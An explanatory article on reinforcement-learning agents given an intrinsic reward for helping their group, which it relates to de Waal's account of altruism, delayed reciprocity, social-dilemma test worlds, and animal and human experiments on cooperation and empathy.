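# Socially aware agents: intrinsic reward for helping one's group and the delayed repayment of altruism

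## The idea and its basic terms

Socially aware agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error and receive an internal reward for helping other members of their group, in addition to the reward from their own task. Researchers build them to study an old problem about helping, which is that the helper usually gives something up immediately, while any return comes later or never. The internal reward is based on one answer from psychology, that helping is rewarding in itself, so the helper has a motive whether or not anyone returns the favour.

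Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Social Awareness*, gave two simulated foragers an internal reward for leaving food to each other. They based the design on the claims that socially aware agents feel intrinsically rewarded when they act for the benefit of their social group, and that altruistic behaviour may put the altruist at a disadvantage at first that later events make up for. For both claims they cite page 281 of the primatologist Frans de Waal's review *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), where de Waal makes a stronger argument than their paraphrase suggests.

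### What de Waal argued

De Waal uses "altruism" as biologists do, for behaviour that benefits a recipient at a cost to the one who performs it, whatever the motive. The standard example is a honeybee that dies defending its hive by stinging an intruder, though it probably feels something closer to aggression than to kindness. De Waal focuses on directed altruism, which is help or comfort for an individual in need, pain or distress, and he sees three ways it can arise.

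An altruistic impulse is spontaneous. The animal sees another in pain, or hears it beg, and helps without seeking any benefit for itself. Learned altruism is a habit of helping, conditioned by past benefits to the helper. Intentional altruism is based on a prediction of what the help will do, and de Waal divides it into two kinds. A helper that expects the favour back is "intentionally selfish", while one that acts because it understands how the help will benefit the other is "intentionally altruistic".

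The remark about delay applies mainly to learned altruism. De Waal writes that altruism by definition begins with a loss to the altruist, and that the good consequences come only after a significant interval, as when the recipient reciprocates, or "not at all", as with care for dependent kin. He calls these "rather poor learning conditions" and thinks extrinsic rewards are unlikely to play much of a role. Animals could in principle help because they foresee a return, but he finds no evidence that they expect returned favours. Most returns come so late that the animal is unlikely to connect them with the original act. He allows one possible exception, that chimpanzees may groom others with later favours in view, though the groomer gives up little. An animal also cannot learn what follows from helping until it has helped, so even a learned habit needs some impulse to start it.

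De Waal therefore concludes that the delayed return cannot be the motive. The argument is stronger against foresight as an explanation than against learning. Nobody can act for the sake of a payoff they do not foresee, almost by definition. But a reward can strengthen a habit even in an animal that foresees nothing, and de Waal claims only that delay makes this unlikely. How unlikely is an empirical question that depends on the longest delay over which a given learner can still learn. The argument also does not rule out planning by people, who can help a neighbour in March in order to get help in July.

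If the return does not motivate the helper, something else must, and de Waal allows for another motive by distinguishing between proximate and ultimate causes. The ultimate cause of a behaviour is the reason natural selection favoured it over many generations. The proximate cause is what produces it now, which includes the situation and the psychological and bodily processes that respond to it. De Waal compares this with sex, which arose because it leads to offspring. Yet animals are, as far as anyone knows, unaware of the connection, and people mostly have sex without children in mind. The motive has become independent of the function, which de Waal calls motivational autonomy.

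Helping could work the same way. Selection may have favoured it because help tends to be returned or because relatives benefit, while the individual helps because of something it experiences at the time. De Waal notes that the hormone oxytocin, released during suckling, may underpin maternal care, and suggests that empathy might make helping rewarding in a similar way. An autonomous motive can also prompt helping in situations very different from those that gave rise to it, as when people send money to the victims of a distant tsunami.

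Sequeira and colleagues' 2011 paraphrase differs from de Waal's account in several places. They replace "by definition" with "may" and omit "or not at all", so the cost now seems to be repaid eventually. They refer to members of a social group rather than an individual in need. They also present the inner reward as a fact, whereas de Waal offers it as a possibility, on the condition that helping really does improve the helper's own state. The agents themselves are closer to de Waal than the sentences that introduce them, because their internal reward favours restraint even when the individual ends up with less. Still, someone who reads only the paraphrase could conclude that eventual compensation motivates the altruist, which is the reverse of what de Waal argued.

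### Reinforcement learning

An inner reward needs a program that can learn from rewards, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that provides such programs. At each time step $t$, the agent observes its situation, or state, $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each situation, and it learns by changing this policy in response to the rewards that follow.

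What the agent tries to maximise is the whole stream of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Sequeira and colleagues set it to 0.9. A reward of 1 then counts as 1 if it comes now, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. With $\gamma$ near 0, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on the immediate reward.

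The value of a state is the discounted return the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. Reward and value often disagree. A stretch of bare ground pays nothing, but it may have a high value because it lies on the way to an orchard. Many methods estimate the value of each action in each state, which researchers write as $Q(s,a)$. In Q-learning, a well-known method that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

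$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Each update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. When a reward comes long after the action that earned it, the agent faces the credit assignment problem of working out which of its earlier actions led to the reward.

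So far the reward could come from anywhere. Extrinsic reward is the payoff an agent gets from its task or environment, such as food or points. Intrinsic reward is an extra reward that arises inside the agent. In psychology the word covers activities that people and animals find enjoyable in themselves, with play and exploration as the usual examples; here it covers internal rewards for acts or outcomes that benefit others. The agent learns from the two together:

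$$r_t = r_t^{\text{extrinsic}} + r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The learning rule receives only the total reward, so it treats a point for taking an apple the same as a point for leaving the apple to someone else.

Fitness is the score an outside observer uses to judge an agent or a population. Sequeira and colleagues define an agent's fitness as the total extrinsic reward over its lifetime, and the population's fitness as the sum over its members. Intrinsic reward is not counted, so an agent can learn from one quantity while its success depends on another. As in the sex example, reward corresponds to the proximate cause and fitness to the ultimate one. The parallel has limits, and Sequeira and colleagues warn that their "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" signals may not correspond to anything in real animals.

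### The donation game

The donation game is the smallest setting in which these terms are useful. One party can give another a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself, where $b$ is larger than $c$. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* introduces the game with two men, John and Bill, each of whose blood contains a factor that the other lacks. Giving blood helps the recipient more than it costs the donor. Let $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, and let both parties choose at the same time. Each entry below is the payoff to the party whose choice heads the row.

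| | The other helps | The other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2 | −1 |
| Does not help | 3 | 0 |

Not helping earns 1 more than helping, whatever the other party does, because it saves the cost. Yet two helpers get 2 each, while two non-helpers get nothing. This makes the game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example of a situation where each party gains by not cooperating but both are worse off if neither cooperates.

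The table does not show when payoffs arrive. Delay arises when the parties take turns or meet repeatedly, as the learning agents do in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, where each plays many rounds with its neighbours on a network. A helper who moves first starts with −1. The benefit of 3 may never arrive, or it may arrive later, either because the recipient returns the favour (direct reciprocity) or because others who know of the help then assist the helper (indirect reciprocity).

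Selection can favour helping even in that last case. Hamilton's rule, a result in evolutionary biology, multiplies the benefit to a relative by the degree of relatedness, which is one half between full siblings. As *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* explains, the rule then predicts cooperation between siblings whenever $b$ is more than twice $c$, as it is when $b$ is 3 and $c$ is 1. Helping a sibling can therefore have an ultimate cause even when it brings the helper no later payoff to learn from, the case de Waal describes as "not at all".

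Suppose one party also receives an intrinsic reward of 1.5 each time it helps. Helping then subtracts 1 and adds 1.5 at the same moment, so it yields 0.5 more than not helping, whatever the other party does now or later. An agent with this reward can learn to help without having to connect helping to a later return. Its extrinsic payoff, however, is unchanged. Two such agents help each other and each gain 2 in fitness per round. If only one of them has the reward, the other does not help, and the one that helps loses 1 in fitness every round, however large its intrinsic reward.

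### Social dilemmas and two test worlds

Social dilemmas resemble the two-player donation game but involve larger groups. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines them as situations in which each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of its examples, officials in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Each resident does better by driving, because one car adds a negligible amount to the smog and a cyclist still breathes everyone else's exhaust. But if all of them drive, they are all worse off than if they had all cycled or walked.

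Time is not part of that definition. Dawes thought most social dilemmas are also "social traps", in which behaviour with an immediate reward leads to long-term punishment, but he noted that some involve no time lag. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, prefer a looser definition in which defection is tempting at least sometimes, and often benefits the individual early and often harms the group late. They also distinguish give-some dilemmas, where cooperating means contributing something of one's own, from take-some dilemmas, where it means limiting what one takes from a shared resource.

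*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to game worlds in which cooperating is a policy that an agent must learn step by step, rather than a single choice. The paper sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones and sets three conditions. Everyone cooperating must yield a higher payoff than everyone defecting, and a higher payoff than cooperating while others exploit you. Defecting must also be tempting through fear (when few others cooperate, defecting yields more than cooperating), greed (when many others cooperate, defecting still yields more), or both. The donation game meets all three conditions. Mutual cooperation yields 2, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection or the −1 from being exploited. Both temptations are present, since defecting yields 0 rather than −1 against a defector, and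 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator.

They call a dilemma intertemporal if, over a short enough horizon, an agent maximises its return by defecting, whatever the rest of the group does. The damage from defection shows up only over a longer horizon.

Two worlds of this kind, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard tests. In the versions Hughes and colleagues used, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

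Cleanup is the give-some case. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. As waste builds up in the water, apple growth slows in proportion, stopping at 40% coverage. Agents can remove waste only by going to the water. They lose no points for cleaning, but they give up apples because, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out, an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. The apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the field. Each episode begins with waste already past the limit, so no apples grow until agents clean the water.

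Cleanup does not quite fit Dawes's stricter definition. Each agent is tempted to let others clean, but if no one else ever does, an agent that stays in the field earns nothing and could hardly do worse by cleaning.

Harvest is the take-some case. There is nothing to clean. Apples grow back on their own, at a rate that depends on how many uncollected apples remain close by:

| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
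|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An agent that takes every apple in a patch gets its points immediately, but the patch then produces no more apples for anyone during the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, so an altruistic agent appears to be doing nothing. It also has no guarantee that another agent won't take the apples it leaves.

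In both worlds, agents can fine each other with a beam, which lets them punish defectors. The agent that fires the beam loses 1 point, and the agent it hits loses 50.

The rules vary somewhat between implementations. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses versions with seven agents, and its Harvest map has four large apple patches and two small ones. *SocialJax* (2025), a faster implementation, keeps the river in Cleanup free of pollution for the first 50 steps, so agents can eat before anyone has cleaned. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts both worlds for agents that run on large language models and hides some of the rules. In its version of Cleanup, an agent must find out by experiment which of 16 ordered pairs of tools works on which kind of waste, and the apples still go to whoever picks them.

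## Why a later repayment is hard to learn from

De Waal's "poor learning conditions" combine three problems: discounting, credit assignment, and the risk that no return comes because the recipient dies, leaves or cheats. Patience helps only with discounting. *Strategically influencing an uncertain future* distinguishes discounting for delay from discounting for uncertainty and notes that the two are positively correlated, so it is hard to tell whether someone who turns down a delayed reward is impatient, doubts that it will come, or both.

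### How long a helper can wait

Suppose helping costs $c$ now and, with probability $p$, brings back a benefit $b$ after $k$ steps. A learner that has estimated all of this correctly does better by helping if

$$p\,\gamma^k\, b > c$$

In the donation game with $c = 1$, $b = 3$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a guaranteed return is worth 1.05 after ten steps and 0.94 after eleven, so helping is worthwhile only if the return comes within ten steps. If only half of all favours are returned, the limit drops to three steps. If fewer than a third are returned, helping isn't worthwhile at any delay.

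Now add an intrinsic reward $h$ that the helper receives at the moment it helps. The condition becomes

$$h + p\,\gamma^k\, b > c$$

With a delay of 20 steps, a certain return is worth only 0.36, so $h$ has to supply the remaining 0.64.

| Delay in steps | Intrinsic reward needed if the return is certain | Intrinsic reward needed if half of favours come back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none |
| 10 | none | 0.48 |
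| 20 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the discount factor. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the ten-step limit to 109 steps. The formula also assumes that the learner knows a return is coming. A learner that never connects the return with the help behaves as if $p$ were zero, however reliable its partners are, and then $h$ must exceed the whole cost. An immediate intrinsic reward avoids all three problems, but it loses that advantage if it comes late. Researchers have tested this by delaying the intrinsic reward of artificial agents.

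### When the same parties keep meeting

In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers introduced the idea of reciprocal altruism and set out the conditions under which natural selection could lead unrelated animals to exchange favours. Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, list three of them. Helping must benefit the recipient a lot at little loss to the donor, the two must have repeated opportunities to help each other, and they must be able to detect cheats. The donor's loss is immediate, and Stevens and Duque (2016) explain that the donor makes it up later through the long-term benefits of interacting repeatedly. This delay makes cheating possible, because the recipient can accept a favour and then not return it.

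How patient must the donor be? Suppose its partner plays tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the other party did in the round before. An agent that always helps gets $b - c$ in every round. One that never helps gets $b$ once and nothing afterwards. Always helping is at least as good if

$$\frac{b-c}{1-\gamma} \ge b, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

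With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a discount factor of one third is enough. Withholding help for a single round has the same threshold, because it saves $c$ now and loses $b$ in the next round. This is the earlier formula with a guaranteed return and a delay of one step.

For a learner, the discount factor $\gamma$ is different from the probability $w$ that the two parties meet again, though many treatments of repeated games interpret $\gamma$ as that probability and the algebra is the same. The world determines $w$, whereas $\gamma$ is a property of the learner, and in an artificial agent the programmer chooses it. Later food adds as much to fitness as immediate food, so helping a tit-for-tat partner raises fitness if $w$ is at least $c/b$. The learner also discounts later food by $\gamma$, so for helping to be worthwhile to it, $\gamma w$ must be at least $c/b$.

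Suppose the chance of meeting again, $w$, is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. Then $w$ is well above one third, but $w\gamma$ is only 0.27, so the agent learns not to help even though helping would leave it better off. An intrinsic reward of just over 0.19 per favour would correct this. In the opposite case, a very patient agent that rarely meets anyone twice has no reason to help, and not helping is better for its own fitness.

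### Why agents can miss a solution that exists

When $\gamma$ is above the threshold, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its policy alone. But two players that never help are also in equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. The formula therefore shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but does not establish whether agents learning by trial and error will reach it.

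Two Q-learning agents, for example, start by valuing both options at zero and have a learning rate of 0.1. One happens to help while the other does not. The helper receives −1, so its estimate for helping falls to −0.1. The recipient receives 3 while not helping, so its estimate for not helping rises to 0.3. This single favour has made both agents less likely to help. To discover that cooperation is beneficial, they would have to try it together often enough for each to learn that the other's help depends on its own.

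Delay makes this worse because basic Q-learning passes value back one step at a time. If a favour brings a return ten steps later, the agent's estimate of the value of helping reflects the loss on the first pass through the sequence, but starts to reflect the return only on the eleventh. By then the agent has probably stopped helping, apart from occasional random trials. The agent can credit the return to helping only if its later observations depend on whether it helped. Otherwise it credits whatever it was doing in the meantime. Researchers have designed algorithms for delayed or hidden help, but a simple learner doesn't use them.

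### Blue jays and tit-for-tat

Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to separate the effect of discounting from the effect of the partner's strategy. They housed eight pairs of blue jays in adjoining compartments. One bird in each pair chose freely between two perches, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The other had learned to hop to whichever perch lit up, so the experimenters could make it play tit-for-tat or defect every time.

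The free bird got four food pellets if both birds cooperated, none if it alone cooperated, six if it alone defected, and two if both defected. These payoffs are those of a donation game with $c = 2$ and $b = 4$, plus two pellets in every case, so the threshold $c/b$ is one half.

Plays came in groups of four, with 5 seconds between plays and 345 seconds between groups. To vary discounting, the experimenters dropped the pellets into a transparent box. In half the treatments, the box opened after every play. In the others, it stayed shut until the fourth play, so the bird could see its food but not reach it, and defecting no longer brought food any sooner.

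Every free bird went through all four combinations of partner and payment in random order. Before each one, the experimenters used payoffs that made cooperating the better choice, until the bird cooperated at least 80% of the time two days in a row. Then they switched to the dilemma for about 1,000 free choices. The experiment therefore tested whether cooperation lasts once it exists, and sustaining cooperation is much easier than starting it.

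| Partner | Food after every play | Food after four plays |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Cooperation fell towards zero | Cooperation fell towards zero |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Three of eight birds kept cooperating; it eroded in the other five | All eight birds still cooperated at raised levels at the end |

Letting food accumulate for later delivery did not help cooperation unless the partner reciprocated, and most birds needed both. Accumulation had the largest effect on birds that had just defected. After defecting against a cooperating partner, they returned to cooperation 64% of the time when food accumulated and 38% when it did not. After mutual cooperation, the difference was much smaller, 76% against 69%. The birds were not playing tit-for-tat, since they cooperated about half the time even after the partner had just defected.

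Stephens and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of discounting, but their method doesn't fully separate discounting from credit assignment. Holding the food back means that the smaller payoff from one play and the repayment on the next arrive in the same delivery. That could make the repayment count for more or make it easier to connect with the earlier choice.

Four years later, Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2006) described a separate test in *Effects of temporal clumping and payoff accumulation on impulsiveness and cooperation*. Six jays chose between one pellet after 5 to 30 seconds and three pellets after 45 or 75 seconds. Accumulating the food made no difference when choices were evenly spaced. When choices came in groups of four, it made the birds more patient, but only enough to cancel out the extra impatience that grouping caused. All the plays in the cooperation experiment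 came in groups, so the treatment meant to represent normal discounting may have made the birds unusually impatient.

They also went back to the cooperation data and looked at each play's position in its group. Birds cooperated about equally on the first play whether or not food accumulated. The gap opened on the second, third and fourth plays, when cooperation dropped markedly among birds that got their food after every play. (The paper's abstract attributes the difference to the first play, but the results section does not.)

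The break-even formula predicts a different pattern. When food accumulates, the repayment for cooperating on any of the first three plays comes in the same delivery as the cost, but the repayment for the fourth comes with the next group of plays, nearly six minutes later. A bird that weighed those delays would cooperate three times and then defect, yet the jays showed no significant drop on the fourth play. The effect of position also did not differ detectably between the two kinds of partner, even though a partner that always defects never repays anything.

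Stephens and colleagues suggest that the jays may lose their place during the long pause and fall back on their earlier training to cooperate, or that they treat each group as a game with a known end, but find neither explanation convincing. The experiments are good evidence that the timing of food affects whether jays keep cooperating, and weaker evidence that jays weigh a future return.

### Is reciprocity rare in animals?

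Stevens and Hauser use the jays as part of a broader argument. Theorists had shown that reciprocity could work, and people practise it everywhere, yet convincing animal cases were scarce. They blame the mental abilities it requires, and discounting is their first example. They describe the value of a delayed reward with a hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ is the discount rate, not the number of steps as above. Unlike the exponential $\gamma^k$, this curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Stevens and Hauser give rates for three species, the only ones for which they had estimates. The last column applies those rates to a guaranteed return in the donation game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$.

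| Species | Discount rate | Delay that halves a reward's value | Longest delay at which helping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0.67 per second | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Rats | 0.17 per second | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Humans | 0.014 per month | 6 years | 12 years |

The gap is enormous, but it is partly due to differences in method. The animals were waiting for food and the people for money, and Stephens and colleagues warn in their 2006 paper that human and animal studies use quite different procedures. Discounting also varies within a species. Jays strongly prefer immediate food in the laboratory, yet in autumn they start storing acorns instead of eating every one they find. Stevens and Hauser mention this, and it weakens any inference from a laboratory discount rate to behaviour in the wild.

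Their other examples are counting and memory. An animal that cannot tell whether it got back as much as it gave can be cheated. Animals count precisely up to about four and only approximately beyond that, so a rat that has to press a lever 24 times may stop at 20 or 30. Memory fades, and every additional partner means another set of favours to track. In an experiment they describe, people who played a memory game between rounds of the prisoner's dilemma switched to simpler strategies, but their overall results did not differ, so a limited memory does not necessarily prevent cooperation.

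Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, which studied a social game in rats, lists reports of reciprocity in vampire bats, tree swallows, sticklebacks, impala and several other species, but acknowledges that the evidence is controversial. Stevens and Hauser accept that reciprocity could be at work in some of these cases, but object that the costs and benefits are unclear and that exchanges between non-relatives are rare. They also discuss a controlled experiment in which a cotton-top tamarin could pull a tool that fed its partner but not itself. The tamarins pulled much more often for partners that always pulled for them. Even for these partners, though, they pulled less than half the time, and less often as the game went on.

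The design of the game may also matter. In *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, Chia and Dubois (2017) had mated zebra finches take turns as donor, whereas the jays had chosen simultaneously. All the pairs came to cooperate without being trained to do so. Chia and Dubois had first tested each bird's impulse control by putting seeds in a transparent cylinder that the bird had to walk around. Birds that did well on this test cooperated 41% of the time, compared with 27% for birds that kept bumping into the cylinder.

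The more controlled birds usually cooperated after their partner had cooperated and seldom after it had defected. The impulsive ones cooperated about 30% of the time whatever their partner did, which gave the partner nothing to learn from. With only four pairs, this evidence is suggestive at best. Control here also means the ability to stop an action, which is different from valuing a later reward.

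### Delay and cooperation in people

In a study that Stevens and Hauser cite, people who discounted the future more steeply also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. Some other trait could explain that correlation, so experiments that change the delay are more informative. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* (Persson, Tinghög and Västfjäll, 2024) reviews several.

In one experiment, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and received the payoffs from successive rounds weeks or months apart, instead of all together at the end. The longer the delays, the less they cooperated. In another, group members could keep their money or pay it into a common account that benefited everyone. The experimenters delayed the personal benefit, the group benefit, both or neither by a year. People cooperated substantially less when the group benefit came late, and more when the personal benefit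 did. Delaying the money people keep makes keeping it less attractive, so cooperation depends on the order in which its cost and benefit arrive.

Trust was more robust to delay. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Recipients decided immediately, a day later or three weeks later, and the sender knew which. The delay had little effect on how much people sent or returned. However, the experimenters kept the payment date constant, so senders did not wait longer for their money when recipients decided later. The experiment therefore tested the effect of uncertainty, and whether a recipient's sense of obligation fades within three weeks.

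Persson and colleagues also describe newer theories in which people give later rewards less weight because they imagine future events less clearly than present ones, not because they prefer early rewards as such. If these theories are right, some of what looks like impatience in a reluctant helper is uncertainty about what the repayment will be worth.

These experiments leave out credit assignment almost entirely, because the participants knew in advance that their choices would affect later payments. An animal, or an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world, has to learn this.

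### Altruism as self-control

The psychologist Howard Rachlin proposed a way around the delay that needs no inner reward for each act. He argued that people learn altruism as they learn self-control, by treating individual choices as parts of a pattern. A drinker may prefer each drink to refusing it and still prefer a sober life to a drunken one. Likewise, each selfish act may be better for the individual than the altruistic alternative, though a life of altruistic acts is better than a life of selfish ones. People get the value of the pattern only if they stop deciding case by case. Rachlin's main example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. Weighing the risks and benefits of that act alone would not justify it, but holding back would break a pattern she values.

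He illustrated the parallel with a game for one player. Choosing Y earns $N$ points and choosing X earns $N + 3$, where $N$ is the number of times the player chose Y in the last ten trials. X always earns 3 more points immediately, but it also lowers $N$ by 1 for the next ten trials, which loses the player 10 points in total. Someone who always chooses Y earns 10 points a trial, while someone who always chooses X earns 3. The game is a social dilemma between a person and their own later self, and the harm is hard to notice because it is spread over many trials.

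Rachlin also cited experiments in which grouping choices helped people stick to the better pattern. People playing against tit-for-tat cooperated more when trials came in groups of four than when they were evenly spaced, and became more likely to cooperate as each group went on. Blue jays became more impatient when plays were grouped, and their cooperation fell after the first play. Perhaps people treat four plays as a unit and jays do not, though the procedures differ too much to be sure.

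Ainslie and Haslam (2002), in *Altruism is a primary impulse, not a discipline*, agree that people control themselves by seeing single choices as part of a series. But they argue that the series needs no value beyond the sum of its rewards, because hyperbolic discounting can produce the same effect. Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically at a rate of 1 per day and can have 4 units now or 10 in two days. The 10 units are worth 3.3 today, so they take the 4. If they instead face this choice three times, five days apart, and must decide for all three at once, the small rewards are worth a total of 5.0 today and the large ones 5.4, so they choose to wait. With exponential discounting, the preference would never reverse. On this account, a person resists temptation because giving in today makes it less believable that they will hold out tomorrow.

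Their second objection is to the core of Rachlin's theory. They think altruism mostly comes from the pleasure and pain of sharing other people's feelings, and that self-control often works against it. People sometimes avoid feeling sympathy for someone they expect to ask for a lot of help. The woman at the burning building may be acting on impulse, against her duty to her own family, because she cannot bear to imagine the child burning. Ainslie and Haslam add that if altruism depended on farsightedness learned over a lifetime, young children would show none. *Putting altruism in context* (2002) objects that Rachlin's notion of self-control is too imprecise to be much use in discussing altruism.

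Rachlin's answer also leaves part of the learning problem unsolved. He accepts that rewards at home, at school or in church may be needed to establish an altruistic pattern, and he calls the value that later sustains it intrinsic. So he relies on an inner reward too, but attaches it to the pattern as a whole. A learner would still have to discover that one way of living is better than another, which means comparing outcomes over months or years. The evidence from children counts against long training as the origin of altruism, but it does not rule out Rachlin's account of why some adults keep helping when they feel no sympathy.

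## Evidence that helping rewards the helper

If the delayed return cannot motivate the helper, de Waal proposes that empathy does. He defines empathy broadly, to include everything from catching another's fear to imagining the other's situation. His account begins with perceiving another's distress and ends with feeling better once that distress is over, but there is less evidence for the later steps.

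### From another's distress to the helper's reward

The account starts with what de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston call the perception-action mechanism. They proposed in 2002 that when an animal attends to another's state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of similar states. In people, for example, part of the insula, a fold deep in the cortex, is active both when they feel disgust and when they see someone else's disgusted face. People's facial muscles also respond to pictures of expressions shown too briefly to notice.

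The observer then enters a state that matches the other's. When one newborn starts crying, the others in the room cry too. Mice that see a cage mate in pain react more strongly to pain themselves, but seeing a stranger in pain has no measurable effect. In two experiments from 1964, monkeys refused to pull a chain that brought them food if pulling it also gave a companion an electric shock.

A shared state can lead to two different motives. Personal distress makes the observer try to relieve its own discomfort, and helping is only one way to do that. When a rhesus infant keeps screaming after a punishment, other infants embrace it or even pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves. Sympathetic concern is directed at the other's state. It requires the observer to tell its own emotions apart from those it has picked up from others, and usually to have some idea of what is wrong. De Waal's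 best-documented example is consolation among chimpanzees. Bystanders approach the victims of a fight more often than the aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. Researchers using the same method on monkeys found no consolation. De Waal acknowledges that the monkeys that gave up food in 1964 could have acted from either motive.

Finally, if the help works, the other's state improves, and so does the state that the helper shares with it. That improvement is the reward, and it comes at the time of helping, as the intrinsic reward $h$ in the break-even formula must. (Researchers have since built artificial agents with internal states coupled in a similar way.) But little of de Waal's evidence bears on this part of the account. In 2008, researchers had not yet established that consolation calms the victim, and if it doesn't, the consoler has no relief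 to share. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023) cites one experiment on helpers, in which people who pressed a button harder in response to another's pain showed a weaker neural signature of empathic pain. The paper argues that this task artificially separated acting from helping. The relief may therefore have come from acting, whether or not it helped the other person.

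### Choice tests with monkeys and apes

Researchers can look for this reward by letting an animal choose between feeding only itself and feeding a partner as well. *Giving is self-rewarding for monkeys* (de Waal, Leimgruber and Greenberg, 2008) tested eight female capuchins this way. Each sat next to a partner, separated by a transparent partition, and traded tokens made of painted pipe for food. One kind of token earned a piece of apple for her alone, while the other, prosocial kind earned a piece for each monkey. After ten training trials, she made 30 choices. Prosocial choices became more common during a session, so the analysis concentrated on the last ten choices.

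| Partner and conditions | Choices in the last ten trials |
|---|---|
| Unrelated female from the same group (three rounds) | Prosocial more often than chance each time |
| Close relative | Prosocial more often than chance |
| Stranger from another group | No different from chance |
| Unrelated groupmate who gets a grape, which capuchins prefer to apple | No different from chance |
| Relative who gets a grape | Leaning prosocial, but not significantly |
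| Unrelated groupmate behind an opaque partition | Strongly selfish |

In all four unrelated pairs, the dominant monkey chose the prosocial token more often than the subordinate (69% of the time on average, against 59%). This is evidence against the idea that the monkeys shared to avoid trouble back in the group, since subordinates should then have been more generous. Subjects also turned towards their partners more when picking the prosocial token, before any food appeared, which suggests that they knew what it would do. Since their own food was the same either way, de Waal and colleagues conclude that the partner's food must have had some value to the subject.

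This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The effects with visible partners were modest, and with only eight animals, most only just reached statistical significance. The monkeys gave up nothing by choosing the prosocial token, so the choice wasn't altruism in the biological sense. No partner was in distress, so the experiment tested whether another's gain is rewarding but didn't test relief from shared distress. De Waal and colleagues add that they cannot tell giving from sharing, since capuchins may simply like eating together.

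The empathy account also does not explain the monkeys' choices when the partition was opaque. If the extra value came from watching the partner eat, blocking the view should have left them indifferent, but they clearly preferred the selfish token. This result does count against one rival explanation, that capuchins just pick whichever token brings out more food, because the experimenter was still in full view when handing out both pieces.

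Three years earlier, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, had offered 18 chimpanzees much the same choice, but with a control that the capuchin experiment lacked, in which the other enclosure was empty half the time. Seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose the option that fed both sides 58% of the time with a partner present and 56% when alone. For 11 in Texas, the figure was 48% in both cases. The position of the generous option (left or right, upper or lower tray) affected the chimpanzees' choices more than the presence of a partner. When only one option fed them, the Texas chimpanzees picked it more than 90% of the time, so they were not choosing carelessly.

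In an experiment by Keith Jensen and colleagues, the chimpanzee making the choice got no food either way. It could pull a rope to send food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room. The chimpanzees behaved neither altruistically nor spitefully, according to the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006).

De Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, replied that such results show only that people can create situations in which apes attend to their own interests. He pointed out that shoppers sometimes trample each other at a sale, and nobody takes this as proof that humans don't care about one another. He preferred the evidence from experiments by Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*. Chimpanzees handed a stick to a person who was reaching for it in vain, whether or not they got anything in return, and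 they still did so when they had to climb a couple of metres first. The most interesting result came from the last experiment, in which chimpanzees released a chain so that another chimpanzee could enter a room with food in it, even though they got none of the food themselves.

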